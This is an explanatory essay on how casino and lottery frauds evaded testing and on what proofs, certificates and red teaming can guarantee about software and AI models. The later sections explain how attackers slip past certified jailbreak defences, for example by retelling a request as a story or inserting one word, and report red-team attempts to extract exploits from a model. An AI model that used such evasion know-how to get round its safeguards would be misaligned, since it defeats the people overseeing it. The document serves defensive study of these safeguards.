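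The errors had no effect until a player did several ordinary things in an unusual order. Suppose a player won $800 with a royal flush at $1 a credit. Without collecting the money, the player switched to a different poker game and played until winning again. The player inserted more money, raised the bet level to $10 a credit, went back to the first game and pressed the cash-out button. The machine paid $8,000, the value of the old hand at the new bet level. The trick worked only where the casino had turned on Double Up, an option that let players gamble a win for double or nothing. Most casinos left it off because players disliked it.

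A tester who checked each of these features separately would have found nothing wrong, and the RTP was correct for anyone who did not know the sequence. Suppose, for illustration, that the RTP is 95% and that 10 of those points come from hands large enough to be worth using the sequence on. If a player collects those hands at ten times their value, the 10 points become 100 and the return rises to 185%. The expected rate of this failure was close to zero in ordinary play, but the elicited rate was close to 100% for a player who knew the steps.

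IGT carried the errors into later versions, until 99 programs on thousands of machines contained them. A reviewer who reads only the modifications to a program will not see an old error in the unchanged code. In Ontario, for example, the AGCO may require an independent source code review of the modifications to a control program, depending on their number and complexity.

John Kane, a heavy gambler, found the bug by accident in April 2009 at the Fremont casino in Las Vegas. He pressed the cash-out button and the machine showed a jackpot of more than $1,000, although he had not played a new hand. He told an attendant, who thought he was joking and paid him. Kane then called a friend, Andre Nestor, and the two men spent seven hours trying combinations of games and bet levels until they had a method that worked every time. Finding the exploit therefore took only two experienced players, one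 clue and a day at the machines, with no access to the code.

At first the recipe failed at every other casino Kane and Nestor tried. Then the Fremont's central computer listed Kane's four machines there as its most underperforming games, because they normally earned the casino $14,500 a month and had lost $75,000 in May. A manager guessed that Kane's luck had something to do with Double Up and switched the option off. That stopped the trick, although nobody at the casino knew there was a bug. Kane and Nestor realized that the trick worked only with Double Up on, so they asked attendants at other casinos to enable it. The FBI later put Kane's winnings at more than $500,000 from eight casinos, and Nestor won more than $480,000.

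Payout monitoring had revealed a problem within weeks, but the cause was still unknown on 3 July 2009, when the director of surveillance at the Silverton casino noticed that Kane had won seven jackpots in an hour and a half and that his latest hand had the same cards as the one before. Security staff detained Kane. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's engineers found no sign of tampering in the machines, and one of them used the surveillance video to reproduce the trick within a few days.

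IGT told casinos to disable Double Up immediately and prepared replacement programs. The slot machines were not online, so it had to mail the programs on memory chips. Nestor kept using the trick in Pennsylvania until 31 August, eight weeks after Kane's arrest, when the casino there refused to pay him. Federal prosecutors charged both men, but dropped a computer hacking charge when a judge asked them to justify it, and later dropped the other charges. Kane's lawyer had argued that the two men had only pressed buttons they were entitled to press.

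### Slot machines with predictable generators

For software random number generators in devices approved before 2027, Nevada has only a few design requirements beyond the chi-squared test. The generator must not start from the same value each time, must advance at least 100 times a second on average, and must not draw numbers for future plays. These rules don't prevent someone who knows the algorithm from working out where the generator is in its sequence.

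A small generator shows how that is possible. Take a number from 0 to 15, multiply it by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Repeating the rule produces all 16 numbers once before the sequence starts again. If the game shows red for 0 to 7 and black for 8 to 15, each colour comes up exactly half the time. But each run of five colours appears only once per cycle, so a player who knows the rule can watch five results and work out every later one.

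Generators in real machines have far more possible states, but the player also sees much more than a colour. Suppose a generator has 2⁶⁴ states and each spin reveals 5 bits of information about the current one, as much as seeing which of 32 equally likely pictures came up. In principle, 13 spins give enough information to identify the state, though finding it may still take a lot of computing. Taking a long time to repeat doesn't make a generator unpredictable either. The Mersenne Twister, a generator common in ordinary software, repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 numbers, but anyone who sees 624 of its 32-bit outputs can reconstruct its internal state and predict all the rest, according to Trail of Bits' *CSAW CTF Crypto Challenge* (2018).

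A criminal group in St Petersburg exploited the Mark VI, an older Aristocrat slot machine, by predicting its results. After Russia outlawed casino gambling in 2009, thousands of casinos sold their machines to any willing buyer. The group obtained a Mark VI and its source code and worked out how its generator chose numbers. Riverfront Times' *How St. Louis Casinos Busted a Russian Crime Ring Targeting Slot Machines* (2017) gives the fullest account of the American case.

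In an American casino, a member of the group would film about two dozen spins on his phone and send the video to St Petersburg. Technicians there calculated the machine's position in its sequence and sent back a list of times to hit the button. The phone vibrated about a quarter of a second before each one, to allow for human reaction time. If the generator ran at Nevada's minimum speed, each number would last a hundredth of a second, so even a practised player would often miss, but he could still win far more than he would by chance. Each player typically won more than $10,000 a day, according to an article quoted in *Predicting a Slot Machine's PRNG* (Schneier, 2017). The players tried to keep their winnings on any one machine below $1,000 to avoid attention.

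The scheme came to light in Missouri in June 2014, when several machines at the Lumiere Place casino paid out much more than expected. The US attorney in the case, Richard Callahan, credited a state police corporal working for the Missouri Gaming Commission with the discovery, while another account credits the casino. Surveillance video showed a man holding his phone close to the screen and hovering a finger over the button for long stretches. He had won just over $21,000 in two days. When he returned in December with three other men, security staff at another casino spotted them. Three of the four pleaded guilty and received two-year sentences. Callahan told Riverfront Times that the group had made 15 to 20 trips worth around $100,000 each, which would come to between $1.5 million and $2 million. (Schneier names a different maker, the Austrian company Novomatic, but the FBI's announcement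 of the charges named the Mark VI.)

Aristocrat said it could find no defect in the games. In a narrow sense it may have been right, since a machine can meet every requirement on payouts, starting values and speed and still have a predictable generator. Schneier proposed a generator that keeps mixing in unpredictable input from its surroundings, so that what an attacker learns soon goes out of date. He doubted that anyone could easily reprogram the old machines.

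The Nevada Gaming Control Board added its requirement for cryptographically secure generators in February 2026, and it applies to devices approved from January 2027. Such a generator must pass statistical tests, resist attackers who have learned its internal state, and satisfy the "next-bit test", which requires that someone who has seen all the output so far have no practical way to guess the next bit with noticeably better than even odds. The 16-number generator fails this test because a player who has seen five results can predict every later one.

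A properly built generator of this kind would defeat the St Petersburg method. Nevada's regulators very probably knew of the Missouri case, but that doesn't show they adopted the rule because of it. The standards include no reason for the rule, and the criminal charges concerned casinos in Missouri, Illinois and California, not Nevada. The rule doesn't apply to older devices, so casinos may be running predictable generators for years to come.

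### American Coin

Operators and officials may be able to create a flaw rather than find one. American Coin Machine Co. placed slot machines around Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The state had licensed its partners, Frank Romano and his brother-in-law and father-in-law, both named Rudolph LaVecchia. Regulators later accused the company of putting rigged machines at 60 locations between 1986 and 1989, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Romano contends board didn't reveal evidence*.

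The machines were allegedly rigged with computer programs. Neither a licence nor a laboratory test offers much protection against that. A licence shows that regulators did not object to the owners when they applied, and a test shows that one program was not rigged. Players benefit from the test only if the operator then installs that program.

The Board learned of the scheme from an informant, Larry Volk, who was murdered after the case ended. The partners settled with the state, so no trial tested the accusations. They lost their licences and paid $1 million in fines, $275,000 from Romano and $362,500 from each of the LaVecchias. Romano later tried to reopen the case, arguing that the Board had withheld a memorandum in which Volk cleared him. The Board's lawyer answered that Volk had testified only that he did not know whether Romano was aware of the cheating.

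The oldest sections of Nevada's technical standards for gaming machines date from September 1989, the year of the American Coin case. The timing suggests a connection, but the standards do not mention American Coin, and Nevada may well have adopted them for other reasons.

### Ron Harris

Ron Harris was a slot machine expert at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, whose agents connected laptops to casino slot machines to check that the machines were working correctly. Harris secretly wrote a program for these laptops. Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* describes how, when an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the program installed code that would pay a jackpot on a secret signal. In another account, Harris modified only his own testing unit and used it to rig machines while he was auditing them.

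Sources also differ on the signal. The newspaper's report of the sentencing describes a predetermined sequence of coins bet, while a later account describes a sequence of button presses. The sentencing report is probably more reliable because it is closer to the court proceedings. Both accounts may describe the same thing, since players on many machines bet by pressing buttons.

A sequence of bets works well as a hidden trigger because a tester is unlikely to enter it by chance. Suppose the machine accepted one to five coins and the signal was a particular series of seven bets. There would be 5⁷, or 78,125, possible series. A tester who chose every bet at random would need about 234,000 plays for a 95% chance of setting off the jackpot. A tester who always bet one coin, or always five, would never set it off unless Harris had chosen that series.

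At Harris's sentencing, a deputy attorney general said that casinos had paid out at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots, while Harris's lawyer said his client had made only $15,000. The two figures are probably consistent, because the first comes from the income tax forms of Harris and three companions and the second covers Harris alone. The companions certainly took a share, since one of them agreed to repay $7,000 as her part of two jackpots, according to Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*. Both totals are lawyers' statements, not court findings, and the deputy attorney general said that nobody knew how much the casinos had really lost.

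Harris was caught because of a different scheme. By late 1994 he had written a program that could predict the results of keno and poker machines without tampering with them. (In keno, players try to guess which numbers the machine will draw.) That December, he and a friend, Reid McNeal, used it to win $10,000 from a keno machine in Las Vegas in under five minutes. They then went to Atlantic City and won a $100,000 keno prize. Police arrested McNeal at the casino before it had paid him, and arrested Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas. By 1995, a Nevada state employee had shown that a player could predict some random number generators, 32 years before the state's requirement for secure generators takes effect.

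Rex Carlson, who then managed the Board's laboratory, receives the credit for uncovering the rigged slot machines in Nevada. Las Vegas Sun (1999) reports that the state attorney general's office then investigated Carlson and his colleagues. Carlson said that investigators had obtained their telephone and financial records and asked casinos to search for winnings by them or their relatives. Nobody was charged. Carlson objected that if others in the laboratory had taken part, the cheating would never have come to light. This is a good argument for the innocence of those who exposed Harris, but a weaker one for the rest of the staff, because a colleague who had helped Harris might have been unable to stop the others from exposing him. The attorney general's office replied that it would have been derelict not to review allegations against state employees.

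Harris pleaded guilty to cheating, received a seven-year sentence and went into Nevada's "black book", the list of people casinos must keep out. No clear evidence links his case to a particular rule change. For games that run from a central server, the Nevada Gaming Control Board now requires at least two people to be present and taking part before anyone can obtain administrator access. The system must also log who added, removed or altered a control program, and why. Such rules would make it harder for one employee to do what Harris did, but they first appeared in 2005, a decade after his arrest, and do not refer to him.

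### Eddie Tipton's lottery generator

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for lotteries across the United States. He also wrote the software that drew the winning numbers. The software took a reading from a Geiger counter, which detects radiation, and used it as the seed, or starting value, for a Mersenne Twister. An outside security firm reviewed and verified the software. The draw computer had no network connection and stood in a locked, glass-walled room at the association's offices. Staff could enter the room only in pairs and on camera.

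Tipton added two segments of code to one of the program's files. Before each draw, the code checked the date, the weekday and the time. If all three matched his conditions, it replaced the unpredictable seed with one he could work out. Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery* recounts that late at night before such a draw, Tipton would set a test computer to the date and time of the draw and run the program over and over, writing down every set of numbers it produced. For the 29 December 2010 draw of a game called Hot Lotto, his code reduced the number of possible results from 10,939,383 to a few hundred.

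That made it affordable to buy a ticket for every possible result. An ordinary player with 300 different tickets had about a 1 in 36,000 chance of winning the jackpot. If there were only 300 possible results, someone with a ticket for each was certain to win it.

The trigger required one of three dates (27 May, 23 November or 29 December), a Wednesday or a Saturday, and a time after 8 p.m. A given date falls on one of those two weekdays in two years out of seven on average, so the expected number of triggered draws a year is

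3 × 2/7 ≈ 0.86

A game with two draws a week has about 104 a year, so the trigger affected about 0.8% of them, or one in 121. The weekdays also work out very evenly. In any year that is not a leap year, exactly one of the three dates qualifies, unless 1 January is a Wednesday, in which case none does. From 2005 to 2011, the calendar gave Tipton these opportunities:

| Year | Qualifying date | Jackpot linked to Tipton |
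|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Wednesday 23 November | Colorado |
| 2006 | Saturday 27 May | none known |
| 2007 | Saturday 29 December | Wisconsin |
| 2008 | none | none known |
| 2009 | Wednesday 27 May | none known |
| 2010 | Wednesday 29 December | Hot Lotto ticket sold in Iowa |
| 2011 | Wednesday 23 November | Hot Lotto ticket sold in Oklahoma |

Forgrave adds that the code worked only in non-leap years. This doesn't change the table, because no date in 2008 qualified anyway, but it lowers the long-run average to about 0.64 triggered draws a year.

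The weekday and time conditions barely limited Tipton, since the draws he wanted to rig took place on Wednesday and Saturday evenings, but they kept the code inactive during almost any test in office hours. A laboratory could have run 10 million simulated draws on a Tuesday morning, found no suspicious results, and still not known how the code would behave on a Wednesday night in December.

Testing on the right evening would not have helped much either. The Mersenne Twister still produced the winning numbers, and six numbers from a fixed seed look like any other six. A tester who set the clock to the right moment and repeated the draw many times might have noticed the same few hundred results repeating. Someone who had only the published results had almost no chance of noticing. Even if every triggered draw came from the same 300 results, it would take 21 such draws, or nearly 25 years at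 0.86 a year, for an even chance that any two matched.

The fraud came to light because the prize was hard to collect. Tipton's job barred him from playing, so he needed other people to claim the money. The Hot Lotto ticket, for an advertised jackpot of $16.5 million, went unclaimed for almost a year. Lawyers then tried to collect the prize for a company in Belize without naming the owner, but Iowa did not allow anonymous claims. In October 2014 investigators released a video from the shop that had sold the ticket, and lottery employees in Maine and Iowa recognised Tipton's voice.

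A jury convicted Tipton in July 2015, but on a mistaken theory. Prosecutors had suggested that he went into the draw room in November 2010 with a USB stick and installed a program that later deleted itself. Then a caller told them that Tipton's brother Tommy had won a lottery about ten years earlier, and they began looking for other prizes. Wisconsin still had the computer from its 2007 draw in storage. Examiners found the extra code on it, recreated the conditions of the draw and got the same winning numbers. All six prizes linked to Tipton came from draws on 23 November or 29 December, according to Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016).

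Tipton's code went in after the security firm had verified the generator, according to 2016 court documents reported in Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal*. This suggests that the firm never had a chance to see the code, rather than overlooking it. In Sophos' summary of the same complaint, the file on the Wisconsin computer differed from the one the firm had verified, so comparing the files' fingerprints would have exposed the change.

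The documents give much less detail about the other computers, most of which the lotteries had wiped or destroyed. Tipton later told a court that he had installed the code in 2005 or 2006. The first rigged draw was in November 2005, so at least one machine must have had the code by then.

The Iowa Supreme Court overturned the original verdict in June 2017. It dismissed the tampering charge because the state had brought it too late, and sent the charge of trying to redeem the ticket back for a new trial, according to Midpage's digest of the ruling, *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton* (2017). By then Tipton had agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge covering several lotteries. He received a 25-year sentence and was paroled in 2022. He had sued the state in 2020, claiming it had pressured him into admitting crimes he had not committed. However, the recovered code and the reproduced winning numbers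 are strong evidence independent of his confession.

The association made its main known changes before anyone had found the code. In April 2015 the head of the Iowa Lottery said the association had introduced new draw equipment and software, new cameras and procedures for the draw room, and further separation of duties. These changes responded to the suspected fraud in general, so they provide little evidence about how to stop this particular trigger. The World Lottery Association's *WLA SCS 2024 Code of Practice* (2024), a security standard for lotteries, now has an annex for the Multi-State Lottery Association's games that covers the draw process and the separation of systems. No published source links the annex to Tipton.

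### Inspectors, duties and statistics

Harris and Tipton had the access they needed because their employers had hired them to protect the games. An inspector's laptop should therefore go through the same checks as a slot machine. Someone other than its programmer should read its code, and inspectors should confirm before each visit that nobody has altered it. A tool that can only read from the machine is safer still, because it cannot install anything. These checks make sense even if inspectors are as honest as anyone else, because a corrupt inspector can do more damage than a corrupt player, and can do it on many machines.

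Separating duties helps only if the second person can notice what the first is doing. The association already required two people to enter the draw room together. But Tipton had written the software, and a colleague who watched him adjust the clock on the draw computer could not have seen a few extra lines in one of its files. Suppose one employee in 100 is willing to cheat. If a change needs approval from two people who both understand it and decide independently, the chance that both are willing to cheat is 1 in 10,000. If the second person signs without understanding the change, only the first has to be willing, so the chance rises to 1 in 100.

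A better arrangement would have one person write the program, another review it, and a third install it and confirm that it is the version that was reviewed. Ontario's rule that a game's developers may not certify its source code provides part of this separation. Separating these duties cannot help when the people in charge are dishonest. In the American Coin case, the accused were the owners, and regulators learned of the matter only through an informant.

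Payout statistics helped detect the players. The Fremont noticed its losses within weeks, and unusual payouts led investigators to the phone scheme in Missouri. In both cases the players repeated the same method, so its effect built up in the machines' results. An insider who takes only an occasional jackpot is much harder to detect this way. For a machine with a volatility of 5.6 that takes 100,000 plays a month at $1 each, the 95% tolerance band is about ±3.5 percentage points, or roughly $3,500 a month. One fraudulent jackpot of $3,000 would usually fall within that band. By contrast, Kane's play left four of the Fremont's machines nearly $90,000 below their normal earnings in a month.

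Reading the code remains the best way to find a trigger like Tipton's, provided that the reader has the version actually in use. Investigators could set out the relevant part of his program in 21 lines of plain language, and he had not even hidden it. (A trained AI model could also have a hidden trigger, but nobody can yet read one off its weights so easily.)

Tipton's fraud might, however, have stood out in the list of winners. His brother Tommy, his best friend and an acquaintance of his brother's had all held winning tickets. Hermiston (2016) reports in *Brother of Eddie Tipton arrested in multistate lottery scheme investigation* that when Colorado paid out in 2005, the authorities did not know that Tommy's brother had written the program that drew the numbers. A friend had claimed the ticket for Tommy, so comparing winners' surnames with employees' would have missed it. Checking large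 claims against employees' relatives and associates might still have raised questions years earlier.

Wisconsin's decision to keep an old computer also helped investigators a great deal. For more than a year, prosecutors had relied on circumstantial evidence and a wrong theory of the crime because the other machines were no longer available to examine. Nevada preserves the source code and executable file of every game program it has approved, more than 30,000 in all. Investigators can compare a suspect machine with an archive like this, but only if they still have access to the machine.

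## What can a worst-case guarantee promise?

Tests run during office hours would have missed Eddie Tipton's lottery-rigging code. But nobody could have proved that every draw took its seed from the Geiger counter, because the proof would have had to cover the rigged draws, which took their seeds from elsewhere.

A worst-case bound has three parts: a property, a set of inputs, and a proof that the property holds for every input in the set. Take a program that pays bills for a customer and must not spend more than a cap of C a day. The property is that the day's total, s, never exceeds C. The set contains every possible sequence of payment requests. The program starts each day with s = 0 and pays a request for an amount a only if

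s + a ≤ C

The proof goes one request at a time. At the start of the day, the total s is 0, which is within the cap. If s is within the cap before a request, it stays within the cap afterwards, because the program either refuses, which leaves s unchanged, or pays only after checking that the new total is within the cap. The total therefore stays within the cap after any number of requests, in any order.

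Nobody could establish this by testing requests. If the amount is a 64-bit number, a computer testing a billion amounts a second would need about 585 years to try them all, and that covers only the first request of the day. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes the difference between testing and proof as one between "exists" claims and "forall" claims. A failed test shows that a bad input exists, while a proof covers every input in the set.

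### Proofs about real software

Formal verification means proving properties of software in a form that a computer can check. A well-known success is seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C. A machine-checked proof shows that its code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). The proof took years of expert work, and for a long time the effort required kept formal verification out of most software projects.

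AI has greatly reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work, a collaboration with the company Theorem, took a few weeks and started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a statement that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB. The number of different inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them.

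The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, though Keles says a billion. Nobody needs to read them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a small, carefully verified proof checker will reject any invalid proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the XML library libexpat that let some inputs overflow a memory buffer.

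The guarantee is narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specific entry points into the libraries, for single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing may still satisfy the no-crash property.

Other projects have proved richer properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to verify the code library behind the messaging app Signal. They proved, among other things, that the library authenticates the parties to a conversation and that someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define the security properties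 and the behaviour of the chip. That is 0.4% of the total, but still a lot to review.

These trusted definitions matter because a proof applies to a mathematical model of a program, and the model can be wrong. The proof about the spending cap treated s and a as ordinary whole numbers. Many programs store such numbers in 32 bits, so a total that reaches 2³² starts again from zero. With a cap of 1,000 and s = 900, a request for 4,294,966,500 would give a total of 104, and the program would pay it. Proving properties of the compiled machine code avoids this error, because the model then describes what the chip does with each instruction. It also removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) makes this point and reports a proof covering a complete Linux program on the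 widely used x86 chips. People still have to trust the models of the chip and of Linux.

The statement to be proved can also be wrong, especially if an AI writes it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, cite a benchmark in which leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of existing systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code. In another of their examples, an AI had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim covered no cases and became provable.

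### Randomized smoothing

A neural network has no specification to compare it with, so researchers have tried to prove a more modest property, that small changes to an input never change the network's answer. In 2019 exact methods worked only on fairly small networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided this size limit in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by treating the network as a black box. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer.

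Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. The answer provably stays the same for every image within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. R is the certified radius. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

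Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies "dog". Allowing for sampling error at 99.9% confidence, p is about 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the certified radius is about 1.16.

The formula works because moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the image moves straight towards the region where the network gives a different answer, and the share of "dog" votes falls to Φ(2.33 − d/0.5), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. At d = 0.5, the share is at least 91%. It can't fall to 50%, where "dog" may lose its majority, until d reaches 1.16.

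The 99.9% confidence means that unlucky noise has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a certificate with too large a radius. If p is a true lower limit, all images within the radius get the same answer, not just 99.9% of them. The certificate is a worst-case bound that holds with high confidence, whereas the rule of three gives a high-confidence limit on a failure rate. Sampling limits the radius, though. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p is only 0.99993 and the radius about 1.9.

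Cohen and colleagues measured how often their method gave a correct answer with a large enough radius, using 500 photographs from the ImageNet collection:

| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct without any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger radii need more noise, which makes the photographs harder to recognise. The percentages are themselves averages over test images, so a new photograph may get no useful certificate. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the network mistakes a dog for a cat, the method can certify "cat".

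Within a radius of 1.16, someone can change 1,000 pixel values by about 9 brightness levels out of 255. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and raising every one by a single level moves the image a distance of 1.52. No person would notice the change, yet it puts the image outside the certified set. The network will probably still recognise the image, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote share alone is not enough to certify a larger set. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), other researchers have used different noise to certify sets of other shapes.

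### Certificates for language models

Text has no brightness levels, so researchers had to add noise in other ways. A defence called SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal guarantee. If each altered copy independently has a chance α of defeating the attack, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least half of N copies defeat it. With α = 0.8, that chance is about 94% for 5 copies and 99% for 11.

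The calculation of α assumes that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds in practice, because success rates fall exponentially as more characters change rather than dropping abruptly to zero. The paper instead assumes that such an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε, and sets this bound using data from two known attack methods. This is more realistic, but neither version of the guarantee covers every prompt in a set that a tester can identify in advance. Both limit the chance of failure over the random changes for attacks that satisfy their assumption, which a new kind of attack may not do.

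The defense in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides words instead of changing them. It shows the model a random selection of the words (strictly, tokens) in a request, counts the model's decision on whether to refuse as one vote, and repeats this many times. An attacker who replaces a few words can influence only the votes in which at least one of those words is visible.

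Suppose a harmful request has 100 words, each vote shows 20 of them, and 95% of the votes are to refuse. Two replaced words would be visible in about 36% of the votes. Even if the attacker changed all of those votes, at least 59% would still be refusals. Three replaced words would be visible in 49% of the votes, which could reduce refusals to 46%, short of a majority. The certificate therefore covers two replaced words. Showing only 5 words per vote could extend it to as many as 11, but the model would then have to recognise a harmful request from 5 words.

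This method covers every input in a set. Cheng and colleagues call their certificate deterministic, but their algorithm estimates the vote from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence. Their printed formula for the radius also seems to be wrong. For a ten-word request with six words visible in each vote and unanimous refusals, the formula certifies the refusal against replacing at least one word. But a single replaced word would be visible in 60% of the votes, enough to overturn the majority. Their experiments don't depend on the formula. In them, the success rate of one family of automated attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this is evidence about those attacks, not a guarantee.

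Even with the right formula, the guarantee covers only a small set of prompts. An attacker who retells the request as a story leaves the set, because nearly every word changes. Inserting one word at the beginning can also take a prompt outside it, because the paper measures distance position by position and the insertion shifts every later word.

A certificate from Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, covers every possible prompt. It is meant for systems with a narrow job, such as a chatbot that answers health questions. The main model proposes an answer, and a separate guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, calculates the probability of that answer without seeing the prompt. If the main model's probability is too many times higher than the guide's, the system rejects the answer and tries again, up to T times. For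 an answer of N tokens to which the guide gives probability G, the chance that the system returns it is at most

T × 2ᵏᴺ × G

where k sets how strict the comparison is. An attacker may find a prompt that makes the main model almost certain to propose a forbidden answer. But the prompt has no effect on the guide, so the limit stays the same.

For example, if a forbidden answer has 10 tokens and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 100, G is 10⁻²⁰. With k = 2 and T = 5, the limit is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for any prompt. The limit requires no assumption about the attack and involves no sampling error.

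The limit applies to only one exact wording. There may be an enormous number of ways to word the same harmful advice, and if 20 trillion wordings each had this limit, their combined limit would be above 1, which rules out nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add up the limits for all forbidden answers, and instead report the largest limit among a finite list of examples.

They suggest that an operator who handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year needs a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per request. That is roughly right for a single forbidden answer, since the system would handle about 315 million requests a year. But if 1,000 forbidden answers each have a limit of 10⁻⁹, the certificate would allow up to about 315 forbidden responses a year in total.

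### The difficulty of defining harm

All these certificates replace harm with something easier to define. Cheng and colleagues certify that a vote to refuse won't change, which helps only if the vote was right. Emde and colleagues certify that a chatbot will rarely give certain off-topic answers, but this doesn't cover a health chatbot that recommends a fatal dose, because that answer is on topic.

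Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can state precisely what an engine should do, but no formula describes a good seat. Correctness likewise becomes harder to define as software gets closer to its users, and a language model's answers are about as close as software gets. Whether an explanation of a chemical reaction is harmful depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they intend, and none of that is in the text. A prover could define harm as whatever an automated judge flags, but the theorem would then be about the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

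### Hard limits on damage

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by proving properties of the ordinary software around a model. The proof of the spending cap at the start of this section covers every sequence of requests, whether a person, a language model or an attacker who controls the model sends them, so nobody has to understand the model. The property is also easy to state because spending is already measured in numbers.

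*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one kind of evidence that can support a safety argument, and mentions limits on a system's autonomy as one use. A blockchain company has already used formal verification to prove a simple financial rule. The proof, described in category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, shows that any transaction the network accepts will be able to pay at least its fees, even though some accounts may dip into their reserves. It took four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents were much less help than they are now. The proof applies to a model of the system, so it covers the real code only if the code matches the model.

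A cap keeps each loss small and limited, which is one of the conditions that make an average sufficient in gaming. If an AI agent can spend at most £500 a day, it becomes reasonable to measure its average spending mistakes, since no single day can be disastrous. But the cap has to apply to all copies together, because a thousand agents with the same flaw and separate caps of £500 could lose £500,000 in a day. It also has to hold when copies make requests at the same time. If two copies both read a total of £900 against a shared cap of £1,000, and each then pays £100, the total reaches £1,100.

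Permissions work similarly. If the surrounding software never lets an agent delete files or open a network connection, no prompt can make the agent do either through that software. But an agent with no permissions is of little use, and every permission leaves some room for harm. An agent that is allowed to send email can leak a secret without spending anything. Spending caps and permissions therefore help most when serious damage can happen only through a few controlled actions, such as payments or commands to a machine. They help much less with a chatbot whose most dangerous output is advice, because the harm comes from what the reader does with it.

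## What do deliberate attacks reveal that average rates and worst-case bounds do not?

Nobody can yet prove much about the harm from a chatbot's advice, but a tester can attack the system on purpose and record how often the attack works, which gives an elicited rate. Researchers call this kind of testing red teaming, and they call a technique that gets past a model's safeguards a jailbreak.

Attackers find failures that ordinary use almost never produces, as two gamblers did when they mastered the Game King bug in a day. Attacks also make harm much easier to judge, because someone only has to decide whether the answers the attacker obtained are dangerous, rather than write a formula that covers every possible answer.

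### The attacker budget

An elicited rate of 5% could describe a very secure system or a very insecure one. To interpret it, a reader needs to know who attacked, what access they had, how long they worked, how many attempts they made and who judged success.

The results of an attack can depend heavily on the attacker's skill. The nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four leading models with an automated toolkit and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of broadly effective jailbreaks about tenfold.

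Access covers what the attacker can see and do. In one test from the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic used another language model, without the usual safety training, as the attacker. It could send up to 400 requests, received notice when a safeguard blocked one, and could return to an earlier point and try something else. A user whose account is at risk after a few blocked requests has much less freedom.

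The system card also gives figures for human effort. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task required a working exploit for a publicly known software vulnerability. Another contractor, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing a criminal could turn into a weapon.

Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on who judges it. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible successes, but Anthropic concluded that in all of them Fable 5.1 had done only what its policy allows. In four of the 11, the testers still got a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied critical parts. A regulator who cares about what Fable 5.1 does alone would count no successes, while one who cares about what an attacker can achieve with its help might count four, unless the weaker model could have done as well without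 Fable 5.1. Anthropic expects that it could have, but reports no test of this.

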